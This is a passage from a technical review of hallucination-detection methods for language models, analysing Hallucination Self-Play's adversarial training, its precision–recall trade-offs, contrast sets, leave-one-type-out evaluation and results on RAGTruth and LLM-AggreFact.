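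In one example, described in the paper as cherry-picked, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding a sentence that said the summary followed from the document raised the score to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, that sentence would have changed the verdict from unsupported to supported, even though it gave no evidence for the claim.

Adversarial training should be good at removing this weakness. If a phrase like this fooled HSP's detector, the generator would get a higher reward for adding it to false claims. The phrase would become more common among the hallucinated training claims, and the detector would learn not to treat it as a sign that a claim is true. This would work only if the generator produced the phrase during training, and Yang and colleagues do not report a test with appended phrases.

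The prompted GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It sometimes judged claims by what it had learned in training instead of by the article. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored the unsupported but true claim above the supported but false one in 3.1% of cases. With ordinary articles, it scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in only 0.2%. HSP may not correct this weakness, because its questions come from Wikipedia and a wrong answer usually conflicts with both the passage and the facts. A detector can catch many such errors using facts it has already learned, without reading the passage.

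Length can also help a detector identify hallucinated claims. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often did as well as more sophisticated detectors, because hallucinated responses tended to be longer. But its usefulness varies by task. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses but was close to chance on summaries and data-to-text.

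Their own detector depended much less on length. It applies a simple classifier to the activations of a language model that is given the source and the response. Its AUROC was 0.894 across all RAGTruth test responses and 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length.

Sometimes the cue is the type of task rather than anything in the claim. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response in RAGTruth and nothing else. On responses from Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, close to the 0.733 of ReDeEP, a detector based on a model's internal computations. The rule works because hallucinations are much more common in that task. Yang and colleagues report scores for each task separately, so this cue can't inflate them.

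### Higher recall with slightly lower precision

The changes in precision and recall are the main evidence of what HSP does to the boundary. For the version that writes out its reasoning, Yang and colleagues compare self-play with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a baseline that continues training on RAGTruth's human labels and has no generator. Three rounds of self-play gave higher average recall than RLVR (72.4% versus 63.1%) but slightly lower average precision (77.2% versus 79.6%).

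RAGTruth's test set has 900 responses for each task, so we can use the published percentages to calculate how many more hallucinations the detector caught and how many more false alarms it raised.

| Task | Recall, RLVR to round 3 | Precision, RLVR to round 3 | More hallucinations caught | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.5% to 76.3% | 72.0% to 66.7% | 14 | 19 |
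| Summarization | 60.8% to 63.7% | 78.5% to 78.8% | 6 | 1 |
| Data-to-text | 61.1% to 77.2% | 88.3% to 86.1% | 93 | 25 |

Yang and colleagues report similar gains in the version without reasoning, which they attribute to the detector finding a broader range of hallucinations. A detector would also find more hallucinations if it lowered its threshold but ranked claims the same way. The additional claims it flagged would normally be less likely to be hallucinations than those it already flagged, because it ranks them as less suspicious.

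The results for question answering fit this pattern. Of the baseline's 150 alarms, 72% were correct, compared with 14 of the 33 additional alarms (42%). In data-to-text, 88% of the baseline's alarms and 79% of the additional ones were correct. These are net changes, since the detector may have dropped some earlier alarms. Either result could come from a lower threshold, a better ranking or both.

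In question answering, recall and precision also moved in opposite directions each round. Recall rose to 74.4% in the first round, fell to 71.9% in the second and rose to 76.3% in the third, while precision fell from 72.0% to 65.4%, rose to 68.5% and fell to 66.7%. The mix of training data could contribute to this. Only about 18% of the question-answering responses in RAGTruth's test set contain hallucinations, compared with half of the self-play claims, and training on a higher share of hallucinations should make a detector flag more.

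The change on summarization looks more like a real improvement, since six of the seven additional alarms were correct. The evidence is clearer for the version without reasoning, where one round of self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B's recall on summaries from 66.2% to 69.1% and its precision from 74.2% to 76.2%. This implies six more hallucinations caught and three fewer false alarms. Lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms, so the detector must have changed how it ranks responses, although this evidence is only a handful of responses.

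### Why a higher F1 doesn't settle the question

A lower threshold can also raise F1. F1 is twice the number of hallucinations caught, divided by the number of claims flagged plus the total number of hallucinations. Flagging one more claim with probability *s* of being hallucinated adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises if *s* is greater than about half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, for a classifier with accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can reach.

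If the highest achievable F1 is 0.74, the threshold that achieves it is 0.37. A detector trained to give as many correct verdicts as possible would use a threshold of 0.5. It could raise its F1 by also flagging claims with hallucination probabilities between 0.37 and 0.5, without getting any better at telling hallucinated claims from faithful ones.

A detector can rank responses better than another but give worse verdicts. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their largest activation-based detector with LettuceDetect, which reads the text and marks unsupported passages. Their detector had the higher AUROC (0.894 compared with 0.864) but the lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 compared with 0.792). Its threshold also worked poorly on responses from the two generators that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. Its F1 on those responses was about 0.40, though F1 tends to fall anyway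 when hallucinations are rare.

Researchers would need precision-recall curves for the detector before and after self-play to separate the two effects. Each curve shows the detector's precision at every level of recall as its threshold changes. Suppose the RLVR baseline could match the 76.3% recall on question answering after self-play by lowering its threshold. If its precision there were 66.7%, the same as after self-play, the threshold would explain the whole change. If its precision were only 60%, self-play would have improved the ranking at that point. Receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot recall against the false alarm rate, would allow the same comparison.

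HSP's published results give only one operating point for each detector and task, because the detector returns a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers could easily turn these verdicts into a score by asking for several on each response and taking the share that flag it, as HSP already does to calculate the generator's reward. Ten verdicts on each of the 2,700 test responses would take 27,000 judgments, far fewer than one stage of generator training can require.

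### Measuring the boundary with contrast sets

A curve describes the detector's performance over a whole test set, but it doesn't show whether the verdict changes in the right place when a faithful claim becomes false. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test this. Experts take a test example and make small changes that usually reverse its correct label. The altered versions form a contrast set around the original, and a model passes only if it classifies the original and every altered version correctly. The model's contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes.

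More formally, the correct local boundary around an example *x* is the set of nearby examples with their correct labels:

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Here *d* measures distance and ε sets how far from *x* an example can be. Counting changed words would be a poor measure of the distance between claims, so Gardner and colleagues have experts judge which changes are small but meaningful.

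For the museum passage, a set could start with "In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser." One altered version could reverse the buyer and seller, another could change the year to 1987, and a third could replace the sale with a refusal to sell. A detector fails if it flags every version, including the original, or accepts them all, including the alterations. Lowering the threshold helps only if the detector still classifies the original as faithful.

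Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested models that were at or near the best of their time. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the altered examples, and the model passed 77.8% of the sets. On NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence correctly describes two images, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and the model passed 30.1% of the sets. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and, on most of them, did almost as well on the altered examples as on the originals. On IMDb, their accuracy was 94.3% before the changes and 93.9% after.

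Contrast consistency is a strict measure, and it falls as sets get larger. A model that is right on 90% of items would get every item right in only 59% of five-item sets if its mistakes were independent. Comparisons between detectors should therefore use the same sets, as a comparison before and after self-play would.

The edits in a contrast set usually change the correct label, unlike those in adversarial examples for image classifiers. Gardner and colleagues had experts choose the edits without a model's help, unlike in self-play, because examples chosen with a model could reflect its particular weaknesses. This makes contrast sets a useful independent test for a detector that has trained against one generator. They are also practical to make, since most edits took the experts one to three minutes each.

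Ma and colleagues' pairs can serve as small contrast sets for hallucination detectors if the original summary is faithful, though their own consistency measure is more lenient. It only requires the altered summary to get a lower faithfulness score than the original. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a text, scored the altered summary lower in 91.9% of the pairs with assigned error types, but its AUROC was only 0.601.

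Both results are possible because scores also vary between articles. Suppose a detector scores one faithful summary 0.9 and its altered version 0.8, and scores another such pair 0.5 and 0.4. It responds to the error in each pair and orders both pairs correctly, but no single decision threshold classifies all four summaries correctly.

A longer series of edits can show where the verdict changes. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each correct answer into four versions with progressively more errors. They compared these with reference answers instead of source documents, but the same method could show how many errors a claim can contain before a document-based detector flags it.

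Contrast sets can reveal a misplaced boundary, but they can't confirm that the whole boundary is correct because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write and label every possible variation of an example. A detector could correctly classify museum examples with altered dates and reversed relations and still wrongly accept a claim that the museum sold all its sea charts.

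## Do the gains reach hallucination types left out of training?

A leave-one-type-out test would show most clearly whether adversarial fine-tuning helps with an unfamiliar kind of error, but no published study appears to have run one with a trained generator. The closest evidence comes from detectors trained on fixed sets of synthetic errors.

### The leave-one-type-out test

Suppose the withheld type is reversed relations. The test needs four detectors that start from the same model. This table gives invented results for their recall on reversed relations, with every threshold set to produce the same false alarm rate on faithful claims:

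| Training errors | Reversed relations in training | Reversed relations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% |
| Adversarial | 90% | 42% |

In this example, adversarial training adds ten points when the detector has trained on reversed relations but only two when it has not, so most of the benefit is better detection of a familiar type. Researchers would repeat the test with each type withheld in turn, because one type might be unusually easy or hard to detect after training on the others.

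Keeping a hallucination type out of training takes care, because an unconstrained generator will sometimes produce it. If 2% of 5,000 generated hallucinations were reversed relations, the detector would train on 100 of them. The type may also appear in the detector's earlier training data. Hallucination Self-Play (HSP) begins by fine-tuning on RAGTruth, which has no separate label for reversed relations, so removing them would mean relabelling the data.

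A fair comparison also needs equal resources. Removing a hallucination type shrinks the training set and lowers its share of hallucinated claims, unless examples of other types replace those removed. Training the generator also takes a lot of compute. Training all four detectors on the same number of claims would show whether adversarial errors are better training material. A second comparison, with equal total compute, would show whether the generator is worth training, since the ordinary detectors could use the compute it requires to train on more errors.

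Natural errors would make the most convincing test, but they are scarce. *HalluPeer*'s 1,161 authentic reviews contain only 20 hallucinations. If a quarter of those belonged to the withheld type, the test would have five examples. A detector that caught all five could still have a true recall as low as 57%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Collecting 100 examples at that rate would mean reading about 23,000 reviews.

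Yang and colleagues tested HSP on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact but did not withhold any type of hallucination from training. Some studies use the term "leave-one-out" to mean something other than withholding a type. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), for example, uses it to mean training a detector on one dataset and testing it on five others, and the same types of hallucination can appear in all six.

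### Three error patterns in conversations

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, left some hallucination types out of training, but they did not train a generator. They used three conversation datasets: OpenDialKG, which covers films, books, sport and music; ReDial, which consists of film recommendations; and SalesBot, which has casual chats that turn into requests for a service. The conversation so far takes the place of the source document.

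The researchers took 1,000 responses from each collection as faithful examples. A language model then rewrote each response to fit three patterns:

- Entity inconsistency replaces a name with a wrong one, such as crediting a Chris Brown song to LeBron James.
- A nonsensical response gives no useful information in the context of the conversation.
- Irrelevant content has no connection to the conversation.

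The model wrote three candidates for each pattern, scored them for how hallucinated and how plausible they were, and kept the best. This makes the errors more deceptive, but the choice doesn't depend on the detector's mistakes. Six language models each produced a dataset of 1,000 faithful and 3,000 hallucinated responses. The detector was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on 70% of a dataset and tested on 20%.

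Xie and colleagues also mixed data from two or three of the models without enlarging the training set. The table shows average F1 on entity errors for the six single-model datasets and for five such mixtures.

| Dataset | One generator, entity errors in training | One generator, entity errors withheld | Mixed generators, entity errors in training | Mixed generators, entity errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
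| OpenDialKG | 0.858 | 0.451 | 0.829 | 0.762 |
| ReDial | 0.849 | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.773 |
| SalesBot | 0.932 | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.822 |

The drop on OpenDialKG is severe. Each of these tests seems to contain equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated responses, in which case flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.667. An F1 of 0.451 means the detector caught about 29% of hallucinations if it raised no false alarms, and only slightly more if it raised a few. Results also varied widely between generators, with F1 on withheld entity errors at 0.709 for data from Mixtral-Large but 0.181 for data from Claude 3 Haiku, a recall of roughly 10%.

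Withholding either of the other two patterns barely lowered F1 on it. With one generator, the drop was at most 0.004 for nonsensical responses and 0.010 to 0.024 for irrelevant content. Withholding any one pattern removes about 700 of the 2,800 training examples, so the smaller training set can't explain much of the drop on entity errors.

Xie and colleagues describe the average gap on unseen patterns as small and say their detectors still beat prompted language models by a large margin. That is true of the averages but not of entity errors on OpenDialKG, where the prompted models scored 0.670.

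On ReDial data from Claude 3 Sonnet, the detector oddly scored higher on entity errors when it hadn't trained on them (F1 of 0.731) than when it had (0.533). Without that dataset, the average drop in F1 on ReDial would be 0.195 instead of 0.130. This suggests that scores can vary a lot between training runs, so small differences between the averages mean little.

### What mixing generators changed

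Training on errors generated by several models instead of one raised F1 on entity errors, which were left out of training, by 0.311 on OpenDialKG, 0.054 on ReDial and 0.071 on SalesBot. A detector trained on one model's errors can learn patterns specific to that model, which are less useful for recognising a response that differs from the faithful one by a single name. Several models share fewer such patterns, so a detector trained on their errors is more likely to learn to use the conversation.

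But mixing made the detectors worse on the easier patterns. With mixing, withholding these patterns from training lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.066. Averaged over all three withheld patterns, mixing raised F1 from 0.771 to 0.841 on OpenDialKG but made almost no difference on ReDial or SalesBot. A lower threshold for flagging responses would have the same effects, because the detector would catch more entity errors but also raise more false alarms, lowering F1 on patterns it already caught. Xie and colleagues don't give precision and recall for each pattern, so some of the gain on entity errors may come from a lower threshold.

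The benefit is clearer when the text generator is new but the patterns are familiar. The next table shows mean F1 on text from generators not used in training, with the standard deviation across those generators in brackets.

| Training data | OpenDialKG | ReDial | SalesBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.813 (0.122) | 0.830 (0.090) | 0.895 (0.073) |
| Mixed generators | 0.859 (0.079) | 0.869 (0.063) | 0.907 (0.054) |
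| One generator, without style matching | 0.839 (0.111) | 0.856 (0.078) | 0.908 (0.064) |

Mixing raised the mean and reduced the spread on every dataset. The most extreme case, a detector trained on OpenDialKG errors from Llama 2 13B, scored 0.977 on that model's text and 0.651 on text from the other models, so much of what it had learned was specific to Llama 2 13B.

Style matching is another way to remove such cues. Xie and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet describe the style of the faithful responses, including length and tone, and then added the description to the generator's prompt. This brought the hallucinated responses 7% to 12% closer to the faithful ones by their measures of distance between texts.

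Training with style matching had a small effect on the detector, raising F1 by 0.007 to 0.010 on style-matched test errors. On new generators, the detectors trained without it did better, as the table shows, though it is unclear whether those test errors were also style-matched. The results on new conversation datasets conflict. A summary table lists an average of 0.824 without style matching and 0.867 with it, but the detailed results without it average 0.889.

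### Variety against difficulty

Adversarial training makes errors harder to detect, and mixing generators makes them more varied. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that both difficulty and variety matter, but don't cleanly separate their effects.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from a comparison with errors that followed no set pattern. When the researchers removed the pattern descriptions from the generator's prompt, it produced errors that were very easy to detect. In OpenDialKG, a detector trained on these easy errors scored 0.852 on the patterned errors, compared with 0.920 for one trained on patterned errors. The detector trained on patterned errors scored 0.946 on the easy ones, close to the 0.976 of a detector trained on them. In the other two datasets too, training on harder errors carried over to easier ones much better than the reverse.

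The results for withheld patterns are consistent with this. Detectors trained partly on entity errors handled whichever easier pattern was withheld, but detectors trained only on the two easier patterns often missed entity errors. This evidence is weaker because whenever the researchers withheld one easier pattern, the other stayed in the training data.

Training on a mix of generators isn't always better than training on one well-chosen generator. With entity errors left out of training, Mixtral-Large's data alone gave an F1 of 0.850 on ReDial and 0.911 on SalesBot, while the best mixtures reached 0.816 and 0.873. Claude 3 Sonnet's data did worse than Mixtral-Large's in this setting, although detectors found Sonnet's entity errors the hardest to catch, even after training on them. However, the researchers tested each detector on text from the generator that wrote its training data, so the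 detector trained on Sonnet's data also had a harder test.

The kind of variety probably matters too. Mixing generators helped with new generators but not with new conversation datasets, where average F1 was 0.858 with mixing and 0.867 without. Pandit and colleagues instead mixed two sources of errors. Their detector did slightly worse on HaluEval than one trained on HaluEval alone (an F1 of 0.753 compared with 0.793) but much better on MedHallu. Some of that advantage could come from having more training data.

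Self-play risks making the generator's errors harder to detect but less varied. The generator's reward depends on one detector's weaknesses, so a few high-reward kinds of error can crowd out the rest. All of its text also comes from one model, as in the single-generator experiments, where detectors did worst on withheld entity errors. HSP's gates narrow the range further by excluding many reversed relations and negations. Training several generators from different base models might help, but a leave-one-type-out test would have to compare them with a fixed mixture that takes far less compute.

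### Detectors trained on detailed taxonomies

Another approach is to train on so many types of hallucination that few remain unseen. This can produce a useful detector, but it makes generalization to unseen types harder to measure, because a taxonomy meant to cover every type leaves no obvious unseen type to test.

Xu and colleagues trained their HAD detectors on all 11 hallucination types in their taxonomy, holding none out for testing. Their test set, HADTest, covers the same 11. They also tested on HaluEval, FactCHD (a collection of factual errors) and FaithBench, but there they scored only whether the detector flagged each text.

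The results show that training on a type of hallucination does not guarantee good detection of it. F1 for identifying structural incoherence, such as repetition, was 0.90 after about 2,500 training examples, but F1 for factual inference errors, such as confusing two people or periods, was 0.27 after about 9,000. Detecting factual inference errors often requires outside knowledge, and adding retrieved Wikipedia passages raised the score to 0.52. On FaithBench, the four versions of HAD had balanced accuracies between 44.6% and 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The training data included both contradictions of a source and baseless additions, so a familiar type can still be hard to detect in unfamiliar summaries.

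Bai and colleagues used six hallucination types in InFi-Check, and their synthetic test set contains the same six. Their closest external test is FRANK, a collection of real errors in news summaries that human annotators sorted using the same taxonomy. FRANK therefore tests how well the detector transfers from synthetic to natural errors, but doesn't test it on new types.

Even so, the detectors often failed to name the type of hallucination. The two versions correctly labelled 97% and 100% of the unsupported additions in the synthetic test, but only about 10% of those in FRANK. The measure is strict, since a summary in FRANK can have several labels and the detectors tend to give one. GPT-4o scored only 14% without fine-tuning. When simply detecting whether a summary contained a hallucination, the version based on Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 72.3% for the original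 model.

Bai and colleagues argue that the detector generalizes because it learns detailed types. Their evidence is another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the same examples with only two labels, hallucinated and not hallucinated. Its macro-F1 averaged 69.9 across six outside benchmarks, below both the full detector (83.7) and the untrained model (73.6).

But the full detector also learned to check each sentence separately, quote evidence, explain its verdict and write a correction. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, balanced accuracy on the synthetic test was 20.6% when the detector gave only the type and 90.9% when it gave the full output, so the type labels alone evidently did very little. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two 14-billion-parameter detectors on the same data, with one giving only a yes-or-no verdict. Each scored higher than the other on three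 of six outside tests.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark called HaluCheck, which is unrelated to Pandit and colleagues' detectors of the same name. They built it from more than 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. The factual part contains wrong numbers, invented details and facts attached to the wrong entity. The agent part contains records of AI agents at work, with errors in planning, in using tools or in reading the tools' results. Only the agent part resembles the task of a faithfulness detector, because the factual part tests knowledge of the world instead of agreement with a source document.

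Qiu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on part of this data and tested them on other examples made in the same way. Performance improved, but the test examples contained the same kinds of error as the training examples. On outside benchmarks, the fine-tuned models improved on Chinese text and got worse on English text and agent records. The researchers suspect that differences in error types and in the complexity of the context caused the drop, but they did not sort the outside errors by type to check. Their labels would allow a direct test, such as training on tool-use errors and testing on planning errors.

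### Why type names can mislead

The results of even a proper leave-one-type-out test depend on how the benchmark defines its types, and definitions vary. Belikova and Rykov found three broad approaches. Some benchmarks record only whether or how badly a text is hallucinated, some classify how the text relates to the evidence, and others name specific factual, linguistic or reasoning errors.

A detector can also catch some differently named errors in the same way. In the examples that Xie and colleagues gave their generator, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The faithful response contains the singer's name, the release year and an admission of not knowing the meaning. The "nonsensical" version is identical except that it leaves out the admission. It makes sense and contains no false statement, but it doesn't answer the question. The "irrelevant" version explains what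 3x means in mathematics, which is at least an attempt to answer.

The definitions are so loose that the generator could easily have written similar responses for both patterns. If it did, withholding only one pattern may have left much of that supposedly unseen type in the training data. A better test would withhold both and train only on entity errors.

Authorship could be another cue that the hallucination patterns share. Language models wrote all the hallucinated responses, whereas the faithful ones came from the original datasets. A detector that recognised model-written text would catch hallucinations of every pattern, including one left out of its training. It would have the most trouble with entity errors, because a response containing one can be nearly identical to the faithful response.

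The opposite problem is a single name that covers errors with different cues. These false claims about the museum show both problems:

| Cue | Swapped entity | Unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a noun or name missing from the passage | In 2019 the museum sold a globe to Anna Visser. | In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser, who lives in Rotterdam. |
| Uses only nouns and names from the passage | In 2019 the museum sold a new roof to Anna Visser. | In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser, who opened the museum in 1987. |

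Suppose a detector trains only on swapped entities like the globe and learns to flag new nouns and names. It will catch the claim about Rotterdam and seem to have generalized to an unseen type. But it will miss the claim about the roof, even though it trained on swapped entities. FactCC's uneven results on the AdvFact edits, including its misses on new kinds of number change, show that real detectors also miss some errors of the types they trained on.

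Changing the model that writes the errors can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues made another test set with the same types and editing instructions but had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the errors. The Llama version of their detector correctly labelled 90% of entity errors in the original test and 38% in the new one. Each figure seems to rest on only 21 errors, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the same instructions produced a different kind of entity error when another model followed them.

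*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends focusing on specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination rather than hallucination in general. For a leave-one-type-out test, this would mean defining types partly by what a detector must do to catch them. Researchers could train on errors that add new words and withhold every error that requires checking who did what to whom, however it is labeled.

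Researchers could also test for shortcuts directly by training a classifier on the same errors as the detector, but giving it only the claim and not the source. *PARALLAX* (2026) similarly uses a text-only baseline to check whether detectors that use a language model's activations pick up anything beyond patterns of phrasing. If the claim-only classifier caught the withheld type nearly as well as the detector, the detector's success would be weak evidence that it can compare a claim with a document.

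## Do the gains hold across datasets, tasks and natural errors?

Yang and colleagues tested Hallucination Self-Play (HSP) on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, where most of the errors are ones that language models made without being asked to. Scores rose on both benchmarks, mostly by one to four points. HSP trains the detector on errors that a generator wrote on request, so these gains suggest that training on synthetic errors also helps the detector with natural ones.

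### Scores on RAGTruth

The first four rows of this table are for detectors that only list hallucinated passages. The other rows are for the version that reasons in writing first. Its baseline is RLVR, which has no generator.

| Detector | Question answering F1 | Summarization F1 | Data-to-text F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one round of HSP | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
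| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one round of HSP | 74.8 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, RLVR | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, HSP round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, HSP round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, HSP round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

Yang and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. A rough calculation from the published precision and recall gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for each of the plain detectors' question-answering and summarization scores. Comparing two detectors on the same responses is more precise, because they share many of their mistakes, but the paper doesn't include the figures needed to calculate how much more. The average gains of 1.6 and 1.1 points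 could be partly or wholly due to chance.

Both plain detectors improved with HSP, and they gained most on summarization, by 2.6 and 2.7 points. Self-play used only question answering, so this is some evidence that the gains carry over between tasks. But the detectors had already trained on RAGTruth's human labels for summarization, so the task was not new to them.

The reasoning version improved far more on data-to-text, by 9.2 points, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of its average gain. Yang and colleagues call this strong cross-task generalization, but the baseline was unusually weak. Its F1 was only 72.2 because its recall was low. Flagging every response would give an F1 of about 78, since about 64% of the data-to-text responses in the test set contain a hallucination.

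The plain detectors had no such weakness. They reached 91.5 on data-to-text by learning directly from the annotations, and self-play then added at most 0.1 points. So the large gain appeared only where the detector started with a low score, and after three rounds of self-play that detector was still ten points behind plain fine-tuning. Its average of 74.3 was also below the 78.9 that the plain Qwen detector scored before any self-play.

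The RLVR baseline may also have had less training. Three rounds of HSP give the detector 30,000 samples, while Yang and colleagues don't say how many the baseline used. The fairest comparison is probably with the first round of HSP, which averaged 72.9 compared with 70.1 for RLVR.

They also describe the result after three rounds as comparable to GPT-4o with reasoning, which averaged 74.5. The averages are close, but HSP's detector was much better on question answering (71.1 compared with 62.3) and worse on the other two tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it worked from a prompt, whereas HSP's detector had learned RAGTruth's annotation rules from examples.

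### LLM-AggreFact, dataset by dataset

For LLM-AggreFact, Yang and colleagues used the reasoning version with a different base model, Qwen3-4B. To save time, they fine-tuned it on reasoning already collected from Qwen2.5-7B, so this detector did not start entirely from its own output. They used the cleaned data from Seo and colleagues, 983 claims from the 11 datasets. The table gives macro-F1, with the results for a fixed generator in the last two columns.

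| Dataset | Claims | Fine-tuned | HSP round 1 | HSP round 2 | Fixed generator, round 1 | Fixed generator, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 83 | 66.8 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 91 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 58.1 |
| ClaimVerify | 92 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | 86 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 92 | 86.9 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
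| LFQA | 90 | 88.8 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 79.8 |
| RAGTruth | 93 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| Reveal | 90 | 93.3 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 85.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 87 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 89 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 62.6 |
| WiCE | 90 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| Average | | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

After two rounds of HSP, scores were higher on eight datasets, unchanged on Reveal and lower on RAGTruth and TofuEval-MeetB. Each dataset has about 90 claims, so one claim changes the score by roughly a point. On TofuEval-MeetB, a set of meeting summaries, the score rose by about five claims in the first round and fell by about as much in the second. On WiCE, which consists of claims from Wikipedia, it fell by about three claims and then rose by six. Swings of this size are expected in such small samples.

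The average gain of 1.9 points comes to about 18 claims out of 983. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many verdicts changed, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If 60 verdicts changed, 39 to correct and 21 to incorrect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If 150 changed, with the same net gain of 18, it would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

The detector's score fell from 93.5 to 88.1 on RAGTruth, the source of its human labels, while its average over the other ten datasets rose from 81.4 to 84.0. Perhaps self-play made the detector rely less on patterns specific to RAGTruth's annotations and made it more accurate elsewhere, which would be worthwhile for anyone who needs a general detector. But the fall amounts to only about five claims. It also doesn't contradict the gains in the first table, because this test uses a relabelled subset of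 RAGTruth, a different metric and a different base model.

### A stronger detector without an adversary

Si and colleagues trained their detector, FaithLens, to explain its verdicts and used no adversary. On the 11 datasets used to test both detectors, FaithLens averaged 86.8, which is 2.4 points higher than HSP. Yang and colleagues list FaithLens's average as 86.4, but that figure includes a twelfth dataset, HoVer, on which they did not test HSP.

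About half of the gap comes from AggreFact-CNN, where FaithLens scored 84.9 and HSP 71.4. Only 21 of the 83 claims in that dataset are unsupported, so a few verdicts can change its macro-F1 substantially. HSP scored higher on four datasets: ExpertQA, LFQA, RAGTruth and Reveal.

FaithLens has twice as many parameters as HSP's 4-billion-parameter detector, and it learned from explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. Si and colleagues also trained smaller versions on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which averaged 83.4 and 84.9 over the 12 datasets. HSP's detector scores about the same as these smaller versions, although it had the advantage of a newer base model.

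FaithLens also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in HSP, but on a fixed set of synthetic claims that require several steps of reasoning. Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points to its average, which was 82.6 without that stage. This gain was twice what two rounds of self-play added to HSP's detector. A detector can therefore improve this much without an opponent, though the comparison doesn't show which method is better because the base models, rewards and data all differ. Filtering the training data for correct labels, useful explanations and variety mattered more than reinforcement learning, since leaving it out lowered FaithLens's average by 5.2 points.

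### The collapse with a fixed generator

The best evidence for the adversarial part of HSP is the comparison with a fixed generator, the untrained base model. In the first round, the two averages differ by the equivalent of only about five claims, and the fixed generator did better on four datasets, worse on five and the same on two. Most of HSP's first-round gain over fine-tuning evidently did not depend on training the generator.

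A second round with the fixed generator harmed the detector, which got worse on every dataset and ended with an average of 73.6, 8.9 points below where it had been before any self-play. A second round with HSP, which retrains the generator, did no harm, and the average was 84.4. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed generators fall short because their errors become too easy, but that would make scores level off rather than fall.

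One possible cause is mislabelled claims left over after the detector has mastered the real hallucinations. HSP's selection of claims by reward can raise the share of wrong labels. If 10% of the generated claims are actually faithful and 65% of those survive selection, as in the earlier example, the share depends on how well the detector catches real hallucinations:

| Chance of flagging a real hallucination | Real hallucinations kept | Faithful claims among those labelled hallucinated |
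|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 15% |
| 99% | 10% | 43% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 60% |

A better detector would therefore get worse training data. An evolving generator could prevent this by replacing hallucinations that have become easy to detect with harder ones.

How much harm such labels do depends on how often they reward the wrong verdict. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with unreliable rewards. They define *J* as the chance that a correct output earns the reward minus the chance that an incorrect one does. If *p* is the model's probability of producing an incorrect output, then in their simplified model it changes at the rate

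$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

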